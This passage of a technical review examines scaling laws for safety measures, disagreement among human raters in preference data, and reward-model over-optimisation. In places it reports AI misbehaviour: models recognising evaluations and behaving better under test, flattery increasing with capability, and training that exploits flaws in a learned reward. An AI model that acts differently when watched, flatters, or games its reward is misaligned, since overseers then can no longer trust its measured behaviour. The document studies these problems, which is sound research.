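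| Model size | Flattery | Exploiting the grader | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 285 | 100 | 385 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 109,000 |

A power law through the totals at sizes 1 and 100 has an exponent of 0.64. At size 10,000 it predicts about 36,000 examples, one third of the number needed. The forecast failed despite the wide range and perfect measurements because the faster-growing problem was still small when the developer fitted the curve.

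Canale proves that this happens for any sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. At a given size N, the slope of the total on logarithmic axes is a weighted average:

slope(N) = Σ w × α

Here α is each failure's exponent and w is that failure's share of the total at size N. As the model grows, failures with larger exponents take up a larger share, which raises the average exponent. The slope therefore rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. Unless the exponents are all the same, a fit on small models will underestimate later growth.

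The floor example is a special case of this. The formula 2 + 8x^(−0.5) adds a failure that doesn't change with size (an exponent of 0) to one that shrinks with an exponent of −0.5. The shrinking part makes up most of the total in the early measurements, but the constant part eventually exceeds it. Similarly, if one failure shrinks quickly and another slowly, the total falls quickly at first and the forecast is too optimistic.

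Undetected failures make the problem worse if they are also the fastest-growing. In one of Canale's simulations, which used exponents chosen for illustration, a fit to the failures detected in small models gave an exponent of 0.91. The fastest-growing failure that the developer corrected had an exponent of 1.15, and an undetected failure had one of 1.30.

The proof depends on each failure following its own fixed power law. If a failure levels off or disappears at larger sizes, a fit on small models can overestimate instead. Researchers can get some warning by fitting each failure separately and reporting the slope between neighbouring sizes. In the example above, that slope rises from 0.59 between sizes 1 and 10 to 0.69 between sizes 10 and 100.

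### Does the gap between two conditions narrow?

Sometimes the useful question is whether one error shrinks faster than another. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fit a law to the ratio of two errors:

E₁ / E₀ = γ × F^Δβ

E₀ is the error in a baseline condition, E₁ is the error in the condition of interest, and F is compute. The constant γ sets the ratio at the start, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the other condition's rate. If the condition of interest starts worse, a negative Δβ means it is catching up, and a positive Δβ means it is falling further behind. The team interprets the sign only if it is statistically significant.

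Researchers trained 255 models on three collections of text, over a 100-fold range of compute, and found that performance gaps between kinds of text can narrow or widen as compute grows. On one collection, the models' loss on humanities questions was 29% worse than on science and mathematics questions at the lowest compute, but within 5% at the highest. The gap between American and Canadian English narrowed with more compute, while the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. On one collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English were almost level with American English at the lowest compute, but about 5% and 2% behind it at the highest.

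The results for risky behaviour also varied. Tendencies related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not. Averaging them all would have hidden this difference. However, the models had no safety training, so the results describe their behaviour before post-training, not what post-training can fix.

The same method can compare two ways of training. When Ball used ten times as much training data, CAPE's rate of rule violations fell from 27% of DPO's rate to 19%, but its absolute lead shrank from 13.0 percentage points to 10.6. Anyone reporting that a gap widens or narrows should therefore specify whether the gap is relative or absolute. There are no repeated runs for the smaller amounts of data, so a proper significance test isn't possible, and all the runs used one model size.

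The ratio follows a power law only if both errors do, which means that neither has an important floor. If one method is close to its floor and the other isn't, the ratio will bend, and a straight-line forecast will be wrong.

### Does the score mean the same thing at every size?

All these tests assume that the measurement works equally well on small and large models. With safety, it often doesn't.

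Many safety scores mostly reflect general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability and training compute. Scores for flattery and for the risk of helping to build weapons got worse as capability rose. If a larger model repeats fewer falsehoods because it knows more, it has still improved, but the safety training may have contributed nothing. Researchers can check the training's effect by testing each model size before and after it. Canale also recommends reporting the trend again after adjusting for a general capability score.

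The link between safety and capability depends heavily on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment score in its original 21 models, but only −0.16 when the audit expanded to 40. The correlation was positive within some companies and negative within others. In one test of harmful requests, 11 of 22 models refused everything, so the test can no longer show whether the best models are improving.

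Measured error can also fall because the evaluator misses more failures in larger models. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful at every model size, and a fixed judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from a small model but only 45% of the subtler ones from a large model. The measured error would fall from 9% to 4.5% with no real improvement. Canale's protocol guards against this by running the evaluation twice, once with a fixed attacker and once with an attacker that grows with the model. It also plants known failures so that researchers can estimate how many the evaluator misses.

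Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data, produces a similar illusion. Larger models usually learn from more text, so they may have seen more of the test. Researchers can look for overlapping passages or write new questions. Contamination isn't always a problem, though. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that it had raised frontier models' scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

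The confound most specific to safety is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. If larger models recognise tests more often, measured safety could improve with size while behaviour outside tests stays the same. One partial check is to vary how much a prompt looks like a test and report the difference in behaviour.

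The question of whether larger models are better at recognizing tests is a good case study in how a scaling law can fail. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It measured recognition with a probe, a simple calculation meant to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. The range of sizes was impressive, at more than a hundredfold, but the study listed only one or two sizes from each family apart from Google's Gemma. It also left the Qwen models out of the main fit because their pattern was unusual and other work had suggested contamination.

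In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The probe scores 0.5 at chance and 1 if it separates the prompts perfectly. For the second column, the models themselves had to say whether a prompt came from a test, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Probe score | Correct when asked |
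|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Qwen's probe scores rose, fell and partly recovered, while Gemma's fell steadily. Manek also found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test. The Gemma models came from a different generation than those in the original study, so this wasn't an exact replication, but a law that is supposed to hold across model families should still have covered them.

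The two measures also rank models differently. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest probe score of the four in the table and the worst answers. So we can't infer a trend in one measure of test recognition from a trend in the other. Other safety measures have the same problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same capability label usually ranked models in a similar order. But among tests with the same safety label, refusal or bias, the correlation between rankings was often close to zero or negative.

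This is why a second measure is needed. Canale counts a trend as established only if it holds under two measures of the effort that safety training takes, and with both kinds of attacker. The two measures should differ in more than wording. One might be the number of failures a fixed search finds, and the other the amount of training needed to bring the failure rate below a target.

Some irregular results come from poor test design, which researchers can fix. Held and colleagues found that compute explained 28% of the variation in the models' loss on a multiple-choice test when they scored only the answer letter, but 61% when they scored the letter and the full answer together. It is reasonable to choose the smoothest measure before fitting the law, but choosing it afterwards is another way of selecting the result.

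### Is CAPE's curve a scaling law?

Ball fits CAPE's rate of rule violations with a power law and a floor:

V(t) = V₀ × t^(−α) + ε

This curve has the same form as the pretraining laws, but t is the number of training steps. The exponent α is 0.45 with the open-weight extractor and 0.48 with Claude. The curve describes how one 8-billion-parameter model improves during training, so it is a learning curve.

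Training steps are a resource, so a learning curve could support a narrow law about how long to train, but the evidence is weak even for that. Points along one run are not separate experiments. Ball's training also lowered the learning rate gradually, so a model halfway through a long run differs from one that has completed a run half as long. This difference can matter a great deal. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, lowering the learning rate by the end of each run cut the squared error of predictions for larger models by 98%.

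Ball argues that ε, the floor, falls as extractors improve, and that extractors improve as models grow. A scaling law for CAPE would therefore be a formula that predicts ε from the extractor's size. The paper reports only two values of ε, from extractors made by different companies. The correlation of 0.94 between extraction error and rule violations doesn't show how ε changes with size, because extraction error is an outcome rather than a resource that a developer can buy.

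| Requirement | What the CAPE experiments provide |
|---|---|
| Several sizes over two factors of ten | One size of trained model; three sizes of verifier over a factor of eight |
| One recipe | Plausible for the verifiers, but not for the two extractors |
| Repeated seeds | Five for the main comparison; none reported for verifier size |
| A stated resource | Training steps for the curve, but "model scale" for the claim |
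| Rival formulas | None |
| A larger model left out of the fit | None |
| A second measure | Correct final answers, but not for each verifier size |

The comparison of verifier sizes comes closest to a scaling experiment, and its scores rise with size on all three tasks. But by Canale's formula, three sizes over a factor of eight would give an exponent with a margin of error of ±8.6σ, where σ is the scatter. That is about ten times the margin for five sizes over a factor of 100. Even if the scatter were only 5%, the margin would be ±0.43, so the data can't support a forecast for a verifier with 80 billion parameters.

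CAPE therefore has no demonstrated scaling law. Ball claims that preference training, by contrast, has a fixed ceiling. That claim fails the same tests, because the DPO models were also all the same size.

A researcher could run a better test by keeping the trained model fixed and using the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as extractors. They would fit a curve to the results from the six smallest and test its prediction on the largest. The outcome would need a check that doesn't depend on the extractor, such as human inspection of a sample of answers. Ball reports about 36 hours of training per method on eight processors, so seven extractors with three seeds each would take about a month on one such machine.

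## Does disagreement among human raters set a limit that compute cannot remove?

Some disagreement among human raters averages out as ratings accumulate, so it does not set the fixed ceiling that CAPE's case against preference training depends on. For other disagreement, CAPE is right that spending more compute on raters' choices only measures the disagreement more precisely. The most harmful errors in ratings, though, can occur where raters agree.

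### Slips, shared bias and different values

Suppose two raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one and choose differently. One of them may have skimmed the text, which is a random error. Or raters in general may lean towards flattery, a shared bias that one of the two resisted this time. Or one may want frankness from an assistant and the other tact, in which case their values differ and each would probably make the same choice again.

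Adding more raters corrects only the slips. The table shows the chance that a majority vote picks the better answer, assuming that every comparison has one better answer and that the raters choose independently.

| Number of raters | Each is right 65% of the time | Each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 3 | 72% | 43% |
| 11 | 85% | 37% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 16% |

A reward model pools ratings from similar prompts, much as a vote would, so more ratings can average out random mistakes. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that noisier labels raise the number of comparisons needed to keep the error low. Pooling makes the result worse when raters share a bias. If they lean towards the worse answer by only five percentage points, a large panel's majority vote is much less reliable than a single rater. With more data and a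 larger model, the reward model learns that bias more faithfully.

A developer can't tell from the agreement rate which case applies. Two independent raters who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 54.5% whether they are right 65% or 35% of the time. A strong bias even produces high agreement. If nine raters in ten prefer a flattering answer to the correct one, two raters picked at random will agree 82% of the time, and a majority vote among many raters will almost always be wrong.

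When Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's early preference data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they told crowd workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Hiring more workers to read answers the same way would have produced the same preference.

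The reward model trained on these choices made three confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each time, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. It may have learned this bias from the raters, but Bai and colleagues suggest another cause. The reward model had trained only on answers written by models, whereas people had written the misleading answer in the worst case.

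Differences in people's values create another kind of limit. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want the other, a larger panel of raters measures the split more accurately, but giving everyone the same answer still leaves at least 40% without the one they wanted. An assistant could reduce that share by asking each user which kind of answer they want.

Some apparent differences in values come from missing information. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities. Raters may disagree about the right response only because the prompt doesn't say whether the expert has permission, and an extra sentence of context would settle the disagreement. Bao and colleagues also object to filtering out examples on which raters disagree. Filtering removes raters' mistakes, but also cases where people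 want different things.

A developer needs more than one round of ratings to separate the causes of disagreement. Asking the same person to rate an item twice reveals accidental mistakes, and checking answers against facts from another source reveals bias that the raters share. A difference in values should remain after a second rating and a discussion, and it may correlate with the groups that people belong to.

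### How often do raters agree?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of RLHF, reports that its paid raters agreed with each other 72% of the time about which of two summaries was better. When three raters judged the same comparison, the majority choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. We would expect this improvement if some of the disagreement came from slips. The researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on one set of summaries, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Few of their disagreements seem to have been firm, though some researchers may have deferred to a confident colleague.

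The 30–50% range that Ball attributes to Bai and colleagues is harder to support. Their 63% agreement rate is a single average over about 320 examples of the ordinary test data, so it doesn't show how people judge especially subtle cases. It also compares researchers with crowd workers, so it doesn't measure how often the workers disagreed with each other. The top of Ball's range would be remarkable, because two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree 50% of the time.

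In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) later had 33 annotators on a graduate course re-rate 720 of Anthropic's comparisons, with two annotators for each comparison. Each annotator could prefer either answer or neither. The two made the same choice 59% of the time and chose opposite answers only 19% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them had no preference.

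The same people also scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5. A person's scores implied the same choice as their own direct comparison only 60% of the time, so people contradicted themselves between the two formats about as often as they differed from each other. The pairs that caused strong disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. If stable values caused most of the disagreement, the same pairs should have been contentious both times. However, the instructions were deliberately vague, and the change of format may have changed what people thought they were judging, so we can't attribute all of the inconsistency to slips.

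People's standards can also drift. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored some images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was only 0.54, measured by weighted kappa. The rater seemed to have become more critical, which is neither a careless mistake nor a lasting difference in values. We can't tell from one person how common this is.

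How much raters agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether an assistant knows when to use a preference that it remembers about a user. Two raters agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied to a situation, but only 62.0% of the time on exactly which replies were acceptable, a stricter standard because the whole set of replies had to match. In *Safe RLHF*, workers matched the researchers' judgements in at least 90% of quality checks when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, but in under 80% when they gave a single overall preference.

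Training raters can raise agreement too, but that doesn't always mean they have found the better answer. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of harmless and harmful answers, reports disputes with raters over subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation, which it attributes to the team's overly simple criteria. The team hired better-qualified raters, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Clearer criteria can remove confusion, but on a subject like gun control, raters may agree just because they have learned to apply the developer's view.

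Even careful guidelines leave some disagreement. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers refined their instructions on about 50 pilot examples, then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels on about 1% of items, which the researchers take as a sign that the instructions were clear and that the remaining disputes concern borderline cases. The 1% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because with five possible labels, five people guessing at random would all differ only about 4% of the time.

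Among recent datasets, the one in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) is the closest to ordinary preference data. It has 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts. The experts agreed more on law and regulation (kappa 0.503) than on the arts (0.348).

| Source | Who gave the ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid raters | 72% |
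| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowd workers | About 63% |
| *BeaverTails* | Crowd workers, before and after two months | 60–70%, then 88–92% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Annotators on a graduate course, three options | 59% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts | 71.4% |
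| *PairPref* | Two raters, two questions | 99.25% and 62.0% |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the number of options and the difficulty of the comparisons vary. Even within *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and on how similar the summaries were.

Disagreement may therefore increase as models improve, because raters will more often have to choose between two good answers. Bai and colleagues found weak evidence of this. One of their reward models predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time on answers from their first assistant, but 67% of the time on answers from later, better ones.

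### Does the agreement rate cap a model's accuracy?

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement among its experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their choices. Its model reached 65.68%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous examples.

Agreement between two people is generally lower than the best accuracy a model can reach. If 70% of experts prefer answer A, two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks A matches a random expert 70% of the time. If the correct answer is defined as the one most experts prefer, the model is right every time.

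If experts agree with each other 71.4% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting one expert's choice is somewhere between 71.4% and 82.7%. This cap is as low as 71.4% only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. It rises to 82.7% if they split 82.7% to 17.3% on every pair. The model's accuracy was therefore between 6 and 17 points below the cap, and a better model might close much of that gap.

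Statisticians make the same distinction for the loss. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, write it as:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true split among the labels and q is the split the model predicts. The entropy H(p) is the part of the loss that remains even with a perfect prediction, and the KL divergence is the part that a better model can remove. With a 70–30 split among raters, the entropy is 0.611. A model that predicts 60–40 has a loss of 0.632, 3% higher than a model that predicts the split exactly. Both models pick the majority's answer, so they match 70% of individual ratings. A developer who looked only at these scores could easily conclude that learning had stopped.

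Khorasani and colleagues measured the two parts separately by generating artificial images for which they could calculate p. On animal faces, the entropy was 0.012. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, one network's removable loss fell from 0.160 to 0.026, while that of a network with a different design fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. The second network had nearly stopped improving while its removable loss was still about ten times the entropy, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached the limit set by noise in its labels.

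In statistics, "epistemic" refers to the removable part of the loss and "aleatoric" to the entropy. Ball uses "epistemic" in nearly the opposite sense, for a ceiling that more compute cannot raise. Neither statistical term covers bias that raters share, because both are defined relative to the raters' choices and can't show whether those choices are wrong. If 90% of raters prefer flattery and the model predicts exactly 90%, the KL divergence is zero and the entropy is low, yet the model picks the flattering answer every time.

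There is some evidence that models can do better than individual raters. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, collected about five human assessments for each of 900 answers. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a judge, had an agreement score of 0.583 with the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.320 against the average of the other raters.

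In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the largest reward model learned from crowd workers' choices but agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. It also scored 86% on the test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75%. The test was small, however. The reward model's confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, so a model can score well on average and still have a bias that matters for safety.

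### Do information limits prove that there is a floor?

Some researchers have tried to prove that human feedback must leave an error floor. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, starts with a true target, such as whether an answer is honest, and a human signal that reveals the target imperfectly. The argument has three assumptions:

1. Everything the model learns about the target comes through the human signal.
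2. With enough data, training finds a model that fits the human signal as well as possible.
3. Every model that fits the human signal best does worse on the true target than the best available model, by at least some positive amount γ.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the error on the true target remains at least γ above the minimum, however much data the developer collects. The argument is valid, but the third assumption already includes this lower bound. The first two only ensure that the model reaches the point where the bound applies. The theorem doesn't establish whether real raters satisfy the third assumption.

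Random mistakes by raters often don't satisfy this condition. If raters choose the better answer 65% of the time on every comparison, the model that best fits their choices picks the better answer every time, so γ is zero. But Rodriguez Dominguez lists random noise as one of three parts of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the information lost when people put judgements into words.

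According to a second theorem, about RLHF, any bias that varies between models makes the trained model worse than the best one. A small example contradicts this. If the honest answer is worth 1 and the flattering answer 0, and raters add a bonus of 0.5 for flattery, the honest answer still scores higher, 1 to 0.5, so training picks it despite the bias. A bias causes this kind of error only if it is large enough to change which answer scores highest.

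The experiments don't provide the missing evidence either. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers and tested them on 300 others. The models picked the answer that people preferred between 40% and 44% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results that far below chance suggest a fault in the data processing or scoring, so they can't measure an error floor that comes from human judgement. Accuracy also rose with more data. For the largest model, it went from 35% with 2,000 pairs to 46% with 16,000 and had not clearly levelled off.

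Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, makes a more informative argument by treating the rater as a communication channel. A person first forms a judgement about what they want and then expresses it as feedback, and each step can lose information. Cao's bound on the error is:

error ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

M is the number of different things the person might want, and C is the most information the feedback can carry about which one they want. For each of these targets, the right action has a loss of at most ε, and an action meant for another target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The bound is zero when the last bracket is negative.

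Suppose a user might want any of 1,024 things with equal probability, and an answer suited to one is useless for the others. Identifying what the user wants takes 10 bits of information. If the feedback carries at most 4 bits, a standard result called Fano's inequality implies that the model, whatever its size, will choose wrongly at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10 of the time, or 50%. With the same feedback and about a million possibilities, which take 20 bits to tell apart, it will be wrong at least 75% of the time.

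Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot cross this bound if C and M stay fixed. But C limits the information available for one decision about one target, so it can rise when more people judge that target. Three people who independently give feedback on the same target can supply up to 12 bits between them, and the bound for 1,024 targets then drops to zero.

The limit remains if all the raters fail to check the same thing. If nobody opens the links, even a million ratings contain almost no information about whether the links work. The limit also remains if each user wants something different and gives only one short message. Cao's bound therefore comes from shared omissions and unclear requests, and disagreement among raters is a poor measure of either.

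### What do rankings leave out?

Even if raters agreed perfectly, their rankings could still give the model too little information. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, assume an unlimited supply of error-free rankings, but even these record only which answer is better and not by how much.

They compare training with an election in which each prompt is a voter and each of the model's possible strategies is a candidate. The numbers below follow their example. The model can't distinguish the three prompts, so it must use one strategy for all of them.

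| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Points from rankings | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Under the Borda count, a strategy earns two points for each prompt where it is best and one for each where it is second best. Earlier work found that standard RLHF is equivalent to this voting rule. The rule picks A, although C is nearly as good as the best strategy on every prompt and has the highest total quality across prompts.

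Another voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, all the rankings would stay the same, but A would be the best choice. No algorithm given only rankings can distinguish the two situations, however much compute it uses.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. When prompts greatly outnumber strategies, for any starting model and any training algorithm, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, and they don't show that honesty or harmlessness is such a goal. They think the problem mainly affects reasoning habits, such as going back to check earlier steps, and may not make safety training less effective.

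Random disagreement can help measure how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If 90% of ratings favour one answer, the difference between the two is probably larger than if 55% do. Under the most common mathematical model of raters, the size of the majority indicates the strength of the preference, and enough noisy comparisons can identify the best strategy. This method depends on knowing how preference strength and noise are related, and Zhao and colleagues show that it can fail under another plausible relationship.

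### Can other information lower the floor?

These limits apply to a particular signal, so a developer can add information that the signal lacks. For example, running a program can show whether it works, and retrieving a source can show whether it supports a claim. Rodriguez Dominguez proves that the floor can fall, or disappear, when an additional signal carries enough new information about the target.

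In one test, a reward model trained on human-style preferences was given one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and it picked the correct one 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98.3% when the score gave equal weight to the reward model and an automatic check of the final answer, and to 100% when the check had three quarters of the weight. The check used the same answer key as the test, so perfect accuracy was guaranteed once the check had enough weight. The experiment illustrates the principle but is little evidence about goals that have no answer key.

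The natural remedy for the problem with rankings is to ask raters for some scores. According to Zhao and colleagues, a few scores are enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from a thousand strategies to a million would roughly quadruple it.

Their result assumes that a score measures the same thing whoever gives it, but people use scales very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected experts' judgements of visual quality on a five-point scale. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores each gave at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were more consistent when they compared two images directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev, by contrast, found similar agreement with scores and comparisons. A developer could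 reasonably collect both, using comparisons to rank answers and scores to estimate how far apart they are.

Extra information helps only with the part of the goal it covers. A program that opens every link would have corrected the crowd workers' preference for dead links, but it can't determine how frank an assistant should be with a nervous user.

### A test for the two ceilings

A developer can measure Ball's distinction between technical and epistemic ceilings by varying compute and the training signal separately. The developer first trains larger models, or trains for longer, on the same ratings and pretraining text, and counts any error that disappears as technical. The developer then keeps the model and compute fixed while improving the signal, for example by giving raters time to check facts, and counts any error that disappears at this stage as epistemic.

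Both halves need a measure of error that doesn't come from the original raters, such as a careful check of each claim. Otherwise a model that copied the raters' bias perfectly would appear to have no error.

It is also worth running every combination. In this invented example, the error is the share of answers that contain a false claim:

| Ratings | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters only read the answers | 20% | 14% |
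| Raters check every claim | 17% | 5% |

With the original ratings, switching from the small model to the large one reduces error by 6 points. Better ratings reduce the small model's error by 3 points and the large model's by 9, perhaps because the small model has learned too little to benefit from them. A developer who tested better ratings only on the small model would greatly underestimate how much they help the large one.

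Existing experiments cover parts of this table. Bai and colleagues reduced technical error by training larger reward models on the same ratings, though they measured that error against the workers' own choices. Ball kept the model and the algorithm fixed but replaced human votes with rule verdicts. The violations that disappeared were epistemic, at least for the rules in question. Neither experiment varied both model size and signal quality.

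A flat result in the first half isn't enough to establish a ceiling, because the network that nearly stopped improving in Khorasani and colleagues' experiment was still far from the limit. For tasks with several raters per item, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling from half of the raters and scores the model against the other half, so that the same random rating errors don't affect both numbers. If the model beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the researchers treat this as a warning of a mistake, such as test labels leaking into the training data. A ceiling measured this way applies only to the same kind of input and the same population of raters, so it has to be measured again if raters are shown more context or different people are recruited.

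## Does over-optimising a learned reward become less harmful with scale?

Over-optimisation means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the model serves the true goal worse. Larger reward models and more preference data both delay over-optimisation and raise the quality a model can reach before it begins. No experiment has shown that either removes it. The evidence is mixed on whether enlarging the trained model helps. Nearly all these findings come from experiments that used another model in place of human raters.

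### How training exploits a small error

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water. The model generated many answers, and a small reward model selected the one it scored highest. A much larger reward model, which the team treated as ground truth, then scored that answer.

| Answers to choose from | Answer picked | Small reward model | Larger reward model |
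|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The best-scoring of ten answers was right, but a hundred answers included a description of a tornado that the small reward model badly overrated. Searching more answers for a high score turns up more of these mistakes. Reinforcement learning has the same effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

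Not every error makes further training harmful. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). For an answer that scores c points above average, the expected true quality above average is:

expected quality = c × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality, so more optimisation still helps.

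Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the model moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in the preference data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error caused most of the decline they measured.

A slightly wrong reward can also teach an unintended habit. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that its models began to mention goblins and gremlins too often, partly because a reward signal favoured such mentions. It removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions rose again in that model.

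### What larger reward models change

In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured over-optimisation with human raters, who compared reference summaries with summaries from models trained against the same reward model under different KL penalties. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

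Plotting a detailed curve takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of answers, it labelled the higher-scoring one as better. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

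They used two methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model stays unchanged, writes n answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

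Here α sets the early improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the invented example below, α is 1 and a better proxy halves β.

| KL divergence | d | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

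Halving β doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. With the weaker proxy, a developer should stop at a KL of 4, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers.

In the real experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by being harder to exploit. Over-optimisation therefore became less harmful as the reward model grew, but it did not disappear at any size tested. As long as β stays above zero, enough optimisation will still undo the gains.

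The team chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. Because the prediction was made in advance, this is better evidence than most claimed scaling laws have, though the test extended the amount of optimisation and not the size of any model.

More data also helped, but spending extra compute on the same data made almost no difference. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives an average loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

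A developer can also collect fresh ratings during training and replace the reward model several times. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds add β × d × ln k to the final gain. Each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount, so later rounds would add less than earlier ones. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that other training settings might change this.

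### Does a larger trained model exploit the reward more?

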